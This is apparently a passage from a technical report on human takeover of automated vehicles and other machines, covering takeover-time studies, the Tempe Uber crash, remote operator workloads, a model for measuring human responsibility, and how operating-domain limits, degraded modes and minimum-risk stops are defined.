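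Her paper is an argument about trained control-room staff, supported by a few studies. Drivers' skills should fade more slowly than those of such staff, because most people with an automated car still drive it manually some of the time. But drivers have had far less training than plant operators, and they may have seconds instead of minutes to understand a situation.

### How long does a takeover take?

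*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that reported 520 average takeover times. Their mean was about 2.7 seconds, but they ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes, such as reading. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they were alerted by a sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone, and if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

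A designer can't simply write 2.7 seconds into a safety requirement, because it is an average of averages and many individual drivers were slower. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the spread rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also produce more very slow ones. The slow drivers matter most, because if a fleet makes 100,000 handovers a day and 1% of users miss the time limit, 1,000 handovers will fail daily.

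Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how much takeover times vary between drivers when nothing forces them to hurry. Drivers in a simulator who had only been monitoring the car took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control, but the slowest took almost 26. With a reading task, the median rose to about 6 seconds. Some of the slow drivers could surely have acted sooner in an emergency. But at the motorway exit in the earlier example, where nothing looks urgent, some of them would have missed a 10-second limit.

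Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them than to reach the controls. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, the viewers placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as clip length increased up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

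A driver could therefore have both hands on the wheel after three seconds and still misjudge how fast a car is approaching from behind. Three seconds may be ample for a simple emergency, such as braking on an empty road, but far too short for a lane change, which requires the driver to understand much more.

Researchers have also measured the quality of takeovers, for example by how hard the driver brakes or how far the car drifts. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) pools 51 experiments on the timing and quality of takeovers. Performance was worse when people had been doing another task, especially one that competed with driving for the same mental resources, such as vision. The evidence that shorter time limits make takeovers worse was weak, but most experiments give drivers enough time to succeed,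 so this doesn't show that very short limits are safe.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from driving simulators, which allow researchers to create emergencies without hurting anyone. But participants know they are safe and usually suspect that something is about to happen. They may also face several takeovers in an hour, while a real user might go months without one. Zhang and colleagues found that even one previous takeover makes people faster. Simulators also can't reproduce the effect of a year of uneventful trips on someone's attention. Their results are therefore better for comparing two alarms than for predicting how many people will fail to respond on the road.

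### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the more work a machine does, the worse people should perform after it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the designs by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes on later stages of the four-stage model or a higher level within a stage.

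More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The losses were most noticeable when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) disputed how far the result applies in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested the effect.

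The dispute matters because the meta-analysis covers only 18 experiments, many with students doing simplified tasks. Trained crews with good displays may cope better, so control room designers should test their own operators instead of assuming they will perform worse. Users of cars and home insulin pumps have little training and no crew, so designers of those systems would be safer starting from the pessimistic result.

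### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), when the woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

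Uber's software did all the driving on the route, but it was still under development, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber gave her these tasks:

- watching both the road and the driving system
- keeping her hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal
- taking control in an emergency
- noting unusual events on a tablet

The car detected the woman early enough to avoid her but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

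| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and predicts no conflict | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
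| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back any braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Yet they trained the operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them.

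Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the wait began. If the maximum braking it was allowed still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, it wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other.

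This left the supervising operator as the main protection in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The design might therefore have passed the time-budget test, but only if the operator was paying attention.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road on the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

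The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

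Those conclusions are somewhat at odds. If people in general are poor at the task, a design that depends on one person doing it perfectly is a large part of the cause. But the Tempe crash is imperfect evidence for Bainbridge's argument, because the operator was streaming the programme from the start, against a company rule, rather than trying to watch and gradually losing concentration. The crash is better evidence of how a person behaves after many uneventful trips (she had driven the route 73 times in automated mode) and of what a company can overlook.

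Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the 11 months before March 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events, a job the remaining operator then had to do on the tablet. NTSB concluded that the change gave the operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed the hazard or the operator's phone use.

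### Two crashes in 2024

The operator in Tempe was an employee in an experimental car, so the lesson might not apply to ordinary drivers using a finished product. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes that help show whether it does. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel.

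On 24 February 2024, one of the cars hit a stopped Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver, according to Collision Repair Mag. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the car nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

Unlike the Tempe operator's car, these cars had a system meant to detect when the driver stopped paying attention. CNN (2026) reports that the NTSB found it missed some glances away from the road. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, and recommended better driver monitoring and stronger federal performance standards.

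The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Someone in that condition might have crashed even without automation. NTSB still attributed the distraction to overreliance on the system, and criticised Ford for letting it operate at such a speed. The two crashes show that a driver-facing camera doesn't guarantee that the driver is ready to brake. Judging whether BlueCruise makes driving more or less dangerous overall would require crash rates for comparable trips with and without it.

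### One operator, several vehicles

A remote operator may have to respond to many vehicles, so the delay depends on how many need help at once as well as on the operator's attention. Suppose one person assists 10 driverless taxis. Each taxi asks for help about once an hour, at random, and each request takes about three minutes. The operator is busy a little under half the time, but roughly four in ten new requests will have to wait because the operator is helping another taxi.

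The calculation is too optimistic if the requests have a common cause. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. These requests arrived in a surge, and delayed replies left some cars blocking traffic. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people during such a surge.

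The queue mostly caused congestion, because the staff were advising the vehicles rather than driving them. Adding vehicles also divides the operator's attention. An operator who switches from one taxi to another has to work out where the second one is and what surrounds it. Designers should therefore measure the delay when several vehicles request help at once, including the time the operator takes to understand each scene.

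### Measuring how much a person contributes

A person can respond promptly to every request and still have little influence on the outcome, for example by approving everything the machine proposes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this influence, which they call causal responsibility. It differs from role responsibility, which is the duties assigned to the person.

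The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with several possible results, each with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Z* is the action that the human and machine finally take and *Y* is everything the machine measured, calculated and chose, the person's share of responsibility is

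Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once everything about the machine's part is known. In the model, only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty. The result is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 if the action doesn't depend on the machine.

Suppose a driverless taxi asks a remote operator whether to go around a parked van. The software recommends "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and the operator makes the final decision. If the operator follows 90% of each kind of recommendation, the two actions remain equally common, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty given the recommendation is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is about 47%.

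| How often the operator follows the software | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 100% |

As the last row shows, the score measures how much the person influences the action, not whether the influence is good. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%. The score is also an average, so an operator who overrules the software twice in a hundred requests scores only 14%, even though those two decisions might have prevented two collisions.

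Douer and Meyer avoid the coin-tossing problem in their example by assuming a perfectly rational operator. The operator and an automated weapon both try to distinguish targets from other objects, and the operator makes the final choice. Detection sensitivity measures how well each can tell the two apart. When both had the same preferences, the person's share fell below 20% if the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and was close to zero if it was more than three times as sensitive. A rational operator with poorer information should usually agree with the machine, so a rule that a person must approve every shot can leave that person with very little influence.

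They conclude that merely requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading. This supports the criticism of nominal roles, because a company can give someone full authority to refuse and still build a system that almost never gives them grounds to. To contribute substantially, the operator needs something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information or better judgement about which action to take.

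The model also shows no difference between approval before an action and supervision with a veto, because it ignores time and assumes that the operator always makes a decision. Designers therefore shouldn't use it to choose between the two, which differ mainly when nobody responds.

Experiments give the model some support. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave people automatic aids of differing quality. When the person and the aid had the same incentives, the person's measured influence fell with better aids and rose with the person's own ability at the task, as the model predicted. Participants also judged their own contribution quite accurately. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) is a further demonstration and describes itself as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems. For now,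 the model is most useful for identifying roles that look important on paper but contribute almost nothing.

### Do the remedies work?

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. It also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. NTSB judged that the second person and the monitoring "begin" to address the problem. The evidence supports little more than that, because Uber also cut its top testing speed to 25 mph and changed the software, and nobody can tell which of these measures would have prevented another crash.

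Driver monitoring can keep people's eyes on the road without making them ready to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with real cars on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. After about half an hour of very reliable assisted driving, 76 drivers met an object in their lane that the car wouldn't avoid. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, so a monitoring camera would have rated them as attentive. Many apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

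Earlier alerts suit a planned handover, such as the one at the motorway exit, but at Tempe the software predicted the collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. The form of an alert affects how quickly people respond, as Zhang and colleagues found for sounds and vibrations. But more information doesn't necessarily help. In Weaver and DeLucia's analysis, the extra displays and messages that researchers had tried during takeovers made no measurable difference to performance.

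Bainbridge was already recommending alarms, "even alarms on alarms", for rare events that somebody must notice quickly. But she warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses people, and that somebody still has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic controls to monitor for unusual changes as well, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

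Training preserves skill better than it preserves attention. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Practising fast, accurate reactions requires a very realistic simulator. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults, so they also need practice in general strategies for diagnosing problems. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

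The Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including exercises with motorised dummies that stepped out like pedestrians. She may well have learned from the exercises how to respond to a pedestrian she had seen, but they couldn't ensure that she would be watching the road.

*The ironies of human factors* extends Bainbridge's criticism to the training, procedures and design that engineers often use to make people behave more uniformly. These remedies work only because people adapt them to situations the engineers didn't foresee. Bainbridge had similarly found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. This is a reason not to train a human fallback only in a fixed response, since the person may be there because the designers couldn't write down the right one.

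Reducing workload can help an operator who is overwhelmed, such as the one with 10 taxis, but it can make things worse for one who is already bored. In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, the designs that reduced workload most also tended to leave people less prepared for failures. Giving a bored operator something to do doesn't always help either. Bainbridge noted that plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In one study she cited, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

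Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, rather than any of these remedies. She added that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact, while the operator was still looking at her phone. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

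## What happens when conditions fall outside the capability's limits?

People often can't step in at short notice, so designers also have to decide what the machine will do when conditions become too difficult for it. They start from the capability's operating domain. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a railway example, a system that inspects parts in images. Experts set limits on brightness, rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and shift (up to 5 millimetres). If a part lies at 40 degrees, nobody has evidence that the system will judge it correctly.

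An inspector can reject that image and take another, but a car that drives into a snowstorm is already moving and has to do something, even if its designers never showed that it could drive in snow.

### Competing definitions of the domain

Engineers don't agree on what an operating domain is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of "operational design domain", the usual term for it in driving. The table applies them to a car intended only for dry roads.

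| The domain is... | Does it include snow? |
|---|---|
| The conditions under which the designers intend the system to function (two of the six) | No |
| Everything the system can be exposed to on the road | Yes, if snow falls there |
| A subset of the situations a human driver could deal with | Only if the designers put snow in the subset |
| An abstraction of the system's operating context | It depends on what the abstraction covers |
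| The domain over which the vehicle can operate safely | Only if the car turns out to be safe in snow |

The last definition can make a safety claim meaningless, because if the domain is wherever the car is safe, then every car is safe within its domain. Designers have to state the domain first and then show that the car is safe in it. Osborne and Hawkins agree with Khastgir's definition, which covers both steps. It defines the domain as the environment for which designers built the system and in which it can operate safely.

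Osborne and Hawkins propose a separate "operational domain model", a term SACE also uses, because they think the older term has become too confused. For example, Czarnecki also lets the domain restrict the machine's behaviour and the state of the vehicle, while Osborne and Hawkins would put those restrictions in the safety requirements. Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the domain to limit the safety analysis to what is necessary. Osborne and Hawkins reply that designers may keep the model simple, but the analysis must always be complete.

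The model's operational part covers hours, duration and prohibited zones, and its domain part covers weather, light and nearby objects. For the office delivery robot, the ban on stairways belongs in the operational part and the furniture in the domain part.

Separating the surroundings from the machine's behaviour is useful because designers control only the behaviour, but the separation is hard to maintain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that may drive in fog only by day, with at least 10 metres of visibility and at less than 60 mph. Speed is part of the car's behaviour, but here it is also part of the boundary. (The figures can't be a recommendation, since a car at 60 mph covers 10 metres in under half a second.) Whichever term designers choose, they should define it in writing.

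### The domain designed for and the place of deployment

Manufacturers may have to declare the domain they designed a vehicle for, but that domain may not match the place where the vehicle is used. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA for the UK Department for Transport, therefore adds a "target operating domain", which describes the actual route or area of deployment. For example, a shuttle designed for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres suits a route whose roundabouts range from 4 to 15 metres. If a survey then finds a roundabout of 3.8 metres on the route, the designers must extend the design or the operator must change the route.

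A third term, "current operating domain", refers to the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. A route that matched the design in June may not match it in December, or after a contractor paints new lane markings. The shuttle can then be outside the conditions it was designed for even while it is where the operator intended.

HORIBA MIRA also objects to testing a vehicle in Greenwich and Coventry and then deploying it on an untested route in Milton Keynes. A slightly different road marking, or an object that reflects radar in a confusing way, can change the system's behaviour, and people may not notice the difference. This is a good argument for testing on each route before deployment, although the extra testing makes every new route more expensive.

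Designers could also avoid solving a difficult problem by declaring it outside the domain. To prevent this, HORIBA MIRA proposes that the domain include anything the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet and may have to brake or swerve for immediately. On a university campus, that includes e-scooters. Heavy rain can stay outside the domain because the vehicle has time to stop in a controlled way.

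HORIBA MIRA's rule and SACE differ on at least one case. Hawkins and colleagues treat a flash flood as outside a car's domain because the car can't drive through it safely. Under HORIBA MIRA's rule, a flood would be inside the domain on a road that often floods, because the car may have to brake at once. The car wouldn't have to drive through the water, but its designers would have to develop and test its response, so HORIBA MIRA's rule is the safer of the two.

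### Recognising the boundary

A limit is useful only if the machine can detect when conditions have reached it. Hawkins and colleagues describe an agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then snow, with no obvious moment at which the robot should stop.

Designers are asked to consider four situations: approaching the boundary of the machine's capability from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, the machine may recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it entirely, or detect a boundary that isn't there. The table applies this to a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain.

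| Situation | Early or false recognition | Late or missed recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the limit as the rain gets heavier | The car slows down or alerts the driver unnecessarily | The driver has less time to prepare |
| Crossing the limit | The car hands over in rain it could handle | The car drives itself in rain it can't handle |
| Approaching the limit from outside as the rain eases | The driver may relax too soon | The driver gets little notice that the car can resume |
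| Re-entering the domain | The car resumes while the rain is still too heavy | The driver drives for longer than necessary |

The more dangerous error is usually to treat the car as inside its domain when it is outside. This happens when the software recognizes an exit too late or a return too early. Designers can reduce both risks by having the software treat unclear cases as outside the domain, but each time it wrongly detects an exit, it may hand the car to a driver who isn't ready.

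The machine often can't measure the limit directly and has to use a substitute measurement. In SACE's example, the car relies on the rain sensor that controls its automatic wipers. The wipers switch to rapid wiping at a lower rain intensity than the limit, so the car should detect that it is approaching the limit before reaching it.

A substitute measure is useful only to the extent that it tracks the danger. Osborne and Hawkins advise designers to monitor for a blocked sensor or a loss of grip directly, instead of monitoring the rain that may cause it. By that standard, wiper speed is a reasonable measure of water on the windscreen in front of a camera, but a poor measure of grip, because the road can stay slippery after the wipers slow down.

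Designers also need a safety margin, because sensors are noisy, take time to respond and get worse with age. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. Its software uses a simpler and stricter limit of 12 km/h. If the wind could strengthen by 6 km/h in a minute, and the drone needed 30 seconds to confirm the change and land, the 3 km/h margin would be just enough.

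But the simpler rule leaves out gusts. If the drone measures only the average wind, it could take off in a 10 km/h wind with gusts of 25 km/h, because the software would allow it even though those conditions exceed the drone's real limits. A stricter limit on average wind makes up for the missing gust condition only if the designers can show that strong gusts never occur in light winds.

The range of conditions within a capability's limits can have gaps. A system that looks for tumours in scans might be suitable for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data covers only those ages. It would be wrong to use it for a patient of 55, even though that age lies between the two permitted ranges. Tests can only sample a boundary this complicated, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding simulation and analysis.

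Systems that use machine learning also have a second limit, set by their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this limit doesn't always match the permitted operating conditions. A car may be on a permitted road in permitted weather and still encounter an image unlike anything in its training data. Developers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain, so they can't expect a list of permitted conditions to catch every such case.

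Finally, conditions can hover around a limit. If the wind varies between 11 and 13 km/h, a drone with a single threshold at 12 could start and abandon its landing every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, a deliberate lag. The drone might begin to land at 12 km/h but take off again only after the wind has stayed below 9 for five minutes. Hawkins and colleagues recommend biasing the lag so that the machine detects early that it has left its domain. If the lag is too long, the machine still operates as if it were outside the domain after conditions have improved.

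### A delivery robot in the dark

Osborne and Hawkins show how a capability's limit can depend on a combination of conditions. Customers want the York delivery robot to work at all light levels. In laboratory tests, no single sensor could detect all three test objects (a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container) in every kind of lighting. The effect of darkness therefore depended on which sensors were working.

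The analysis sets a threshold at 11 lux, which is dim even for a corridor. At or below that level, the robot enters a reduced operating domain, which is smaller and has extra restrictions. If the lights that illuminate its path have also failed, it depends heavily on its infrared camera. If that camera fails too, the robot is effectively blind, and continuing may be unsafe.

The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the lights and the camera's health together. A technician who looked only at the camera fault might reasonably call it minor, because it would be minor in daylight. The three conditions also aren't independent. At night, a lighting failure is a likely reason for the light level to fall below 11 lux, so a safety analyst who multiplied three separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of all three occurring together.

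*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. The right-hand column applies this list to our robot. Its details are illustrative, except for the 11 lux and the two failures.

| What to specify | The delivery robot |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The robot can detect obstacles in its path |
| The signals and how often they update | Light level, lighting status and camera status, ten times a second |
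| The threshold | 11 lux or less for the reduced domain; the same with both failures for unsafe operation |
| The response and its deadline | Slow down in the reduced domain; stop within one second if blind |
| Who confirms or resolves the problem | The building's technician |

The deadline matters because a correct warning can still come too late. A robot moving at 1 m/s that last detected 3 metres of clear floor has at most three seconds before it enters space it hasn't checked. It has less if someone steps into the corridor.

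Monitors can fail too, through old data, a wrong threshold or a lost connection. Osborne and Hawkins add a second layer of monitoring, which checks that the robot has slowed down after the first monitor told it to. The designers still have to decide what happens if it hasn't. They also need hysteresis, because fast-moving clouds could make the light level repeatedly cross 11 lux, and the robot would keep speeding up and slowing down.

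### Three strategies for degraded conditions

A reduced operating domain lets a machine keep working after a fault instead of stopping at once. Colwell and colleagues proposed this idea as a "restricted operational domain" and applied it to faults in the vehicle. Osborne and Hawkins extended it to changes in the environment and to combinations of the two, such as a broken camera in a dark corridor.

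For example, if a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, it can continue at low speed with its short-range sensors until it reaches a safe place. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to brake, while one travelling at 3 m/s needs just over a metre. The slower shuttle can therefore stop for obstacles it detects much later.

SACE offers three strategies for conditions like these:

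1. Keep the whole capability but use it in a smaller domain.
2. Keep the domain but reduce the capability.
3. Do both.

Hawkins and colleagues apply all three strategies to their example of the car in emergency roadworks. Under the first, the car continues to drive itself at a lower maximum speed. Under the second, it may travel at normal speed but only keeps its lane. Under the third, it slows down and only keeps its lane.

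The great advantage of the first strategy is that it doesn't need a driver who is ready. Lower speed gives the car more time to detect a worker or a cone, but it doesn't help the car interpret what it detects. At 30 mph instead of 70, the software could still follow the old lane markings into a closed lane. The designers would need evidence that the car can interpret temporary layouts as well as brake in time.

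The second strategy is demanding for the driver, who has to take over everything except lane-keeping in an unusual place without much warning. Roadworks are also especially likely to disrupt lane-keeping, because it relies on markings that may be missing or contradictory. Designers who reduce a capability should keep the functions that the new conditions affect least. Here, it might be better to keep automatic braking than steering.

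The third strategy gives the driver more time but still divides the driving between two parties. For an ordinary car with a driver who has been reading, the first strategy seems best if the car can handle the layout. If it can't, the car should slow down early and hand over all the driving before it reaches the first cone.

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its operator may plan to have a remote driver steer it through the roadworks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the radio link fails halfway through, the remote driver can't control the taxi, and the automated system can't safely take over because it is already outside its domain.

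One proposal is to allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimum-risk condition without its connection to the remote driver, using a separate on-board system built just for that purpose. The requirement makes sense because a vehicle manufacturer can't guarantee a mobile network, but it may rule out some of the roadworks for which operators most want remote drivers. A system that can stop safely among cones and workers may be nearly as hard to build as one that can drive past them. So far the proposal is a concept with a worked example.

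Designers need to record which reductions they allow. HORIBA MIRA suggests listing each operating domain, each set of behaviours and each "minimum equipment list", which names the parts that must be working. A table then marks every combination as permitted or forbidden. Three domains, two sets of behaviours and two equipment lists give 12 combinations. That is manageable, and it forces someone to decide in advance whether, for example, a shuttle with a broken sensor may reverse in the rain.

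### Which changes of state are dangerous?

SACE describes a machine's position with four states, according to whether it is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1: normal autonomous operation | State 2: autonomous operation without the usual assurance |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3: for example, a person drives by choice | State 4: for example, a person drives in heavy snow |

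There are 12 possible changes between states. The obvious danger is a change from state 1 to state 2, in which conditions worsen and the machine keeps operating autonomously. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this will sometimes happen but expect it to be brief. Changes from state 3 or 4 to state 2 should never happen, because the machine would be starting to operate autonomously in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe.

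Changes from state 1 to state 3 or 4 should be safe if the person takes control successfully and in time. Hawkins and colleagues say the change from state 2 to state 4 "should be safe" without adding that condition, but it matters even more there because the machine is already in difficulty when it gives up control. The four states also don't distinguish between a car with an attentive driver and one whose automation has switched off with nobody driving. Both count as "not operating autonomously", so designers should add a state for a machine that nobody controls.

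The order of the changes matters for the ship that navigates by itself only in wide channels. It is best for the crew to take over while the ship is still in wide water (state 1 to state 3) and then enter the narrow stretch with the crew in control (state 3 to state 4). If the system requests a handover only at the boundary, any delay by the crew puts the ship in state 2, still navigating by itself in a channel that is too narrow.

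When the channel widens, the sequence runs in reverse. In a seaway with ten narrow stretches, the ship and crew would exchange control 20 times, and each exchange could go wrong. To reduce the number of exchanges, the ship could use hysteresis, leaving control with the crew until it reached a long wide stretch. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it could also choose a route with wider channels. The first option uses more of the crew's time, and the second may lengthen the voyage.

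What a ship can safely do also depends on whether its crew is ready. Brettin and colleagues describe Rødseth and colleagues' "operational envelope" for ships, which includes the abilities of the human operators and the fallbacks as well as the surroundings. Designers using this approach can set different limits for a narrow channel depending on whether the officer is at the controls or asleep.

### When carrying on is safer than handing over

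When a machine is outside its domain, giving up control at once may not be safe, because someone has to take over. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after a takeover. If no one is available, or the handover fails, Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing autonomously may be the safest option.

Suppose a car enters dense fog, which its domain excludes, while its user is asleep. If the automated system switches off, nobody is steering. If it wakes the user and hands over control three seconds later, the user may not yet know which lane the car is in. The system isn't reliable in fog, but it may still detect the lane with its radar and map, and it already has the car's speed and position. Slowing down and continuing to the next lay-by could well be the least dangerous choice.

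The argument depends on a comparison of risks, so designers need evidence for both sides, including how well the machine performs just outside its domain, which they might otherwise never test. SACE requires them to describe the surroundings outside the domain, analyse the hazardous scenarios there, and prove that the machine follows its planned strategy. Hawkins and colleagues concede that analysts can only consider conditions they can imagine.

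Continuing also needs a limit. Without one, a vehicle meant to continue only briefly could drive in fog for an hour because the user never woke up. A designer could set a maximum time or distance, require a lower speed, and make the machine head for a particular kind of place. The machine should also keep trying to alert the user.

### Stopping and the minimum-risk condition

When a machine can't continue its task, it should reach a minimum-risk condition. J3016 defines this for road vehicles as a stable, stopped condition, but stopping may not reduce the risk enough. Brettin and colleagues distinguish the minimum-risk condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For example, the best condition a damaged car can reach may still pose an unreasonable risk.

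In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. They concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be unsafe. Stopping undamaged depends on luck if the car brakes without checking its surroundings.

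*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way a vehicle stops both affect safety after a fault. A car that recognises early that it is nearing a limit can choose among more places to stop, which is another reason to monitor conditions before they reach that limit.

HORIBA MIRA would judge each stopping place against the actual route. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable where the shuttle has its own lane, or where other traffic can easily pass. It isn't acceptable if drivers would have to overtake into oncoming traffic, especially if the shuttle is likely to stop often. Where possible, HORIBA MIRA prefers backup systems that let the vehicle continue in a degraded mode, so that it rarely has to stop.

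Other machines need different conditions. A submersible that sinks below its permitted depth should rise until it is back inside its domain. A drone blown out to sea by a storm shouldn't land, because there is only water beneath it. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can't usefully stop, so it turns its solar panels towards the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and waits for commands.

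A vehicle may also need several minimum-risk conditions, because some faults limit where it can go. A shuttle with a failed long-range sensor can drive slowly to a lay-by, but one that has lost its steering may be able to stop only in its lane. If its route includes a narrow bridge where nobody could pass a stopped shuttle, the designers have to make a steering failure there unlikely enough, or the operator has to choose another route.

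## How is a system-level need refined into separate capability definitions?

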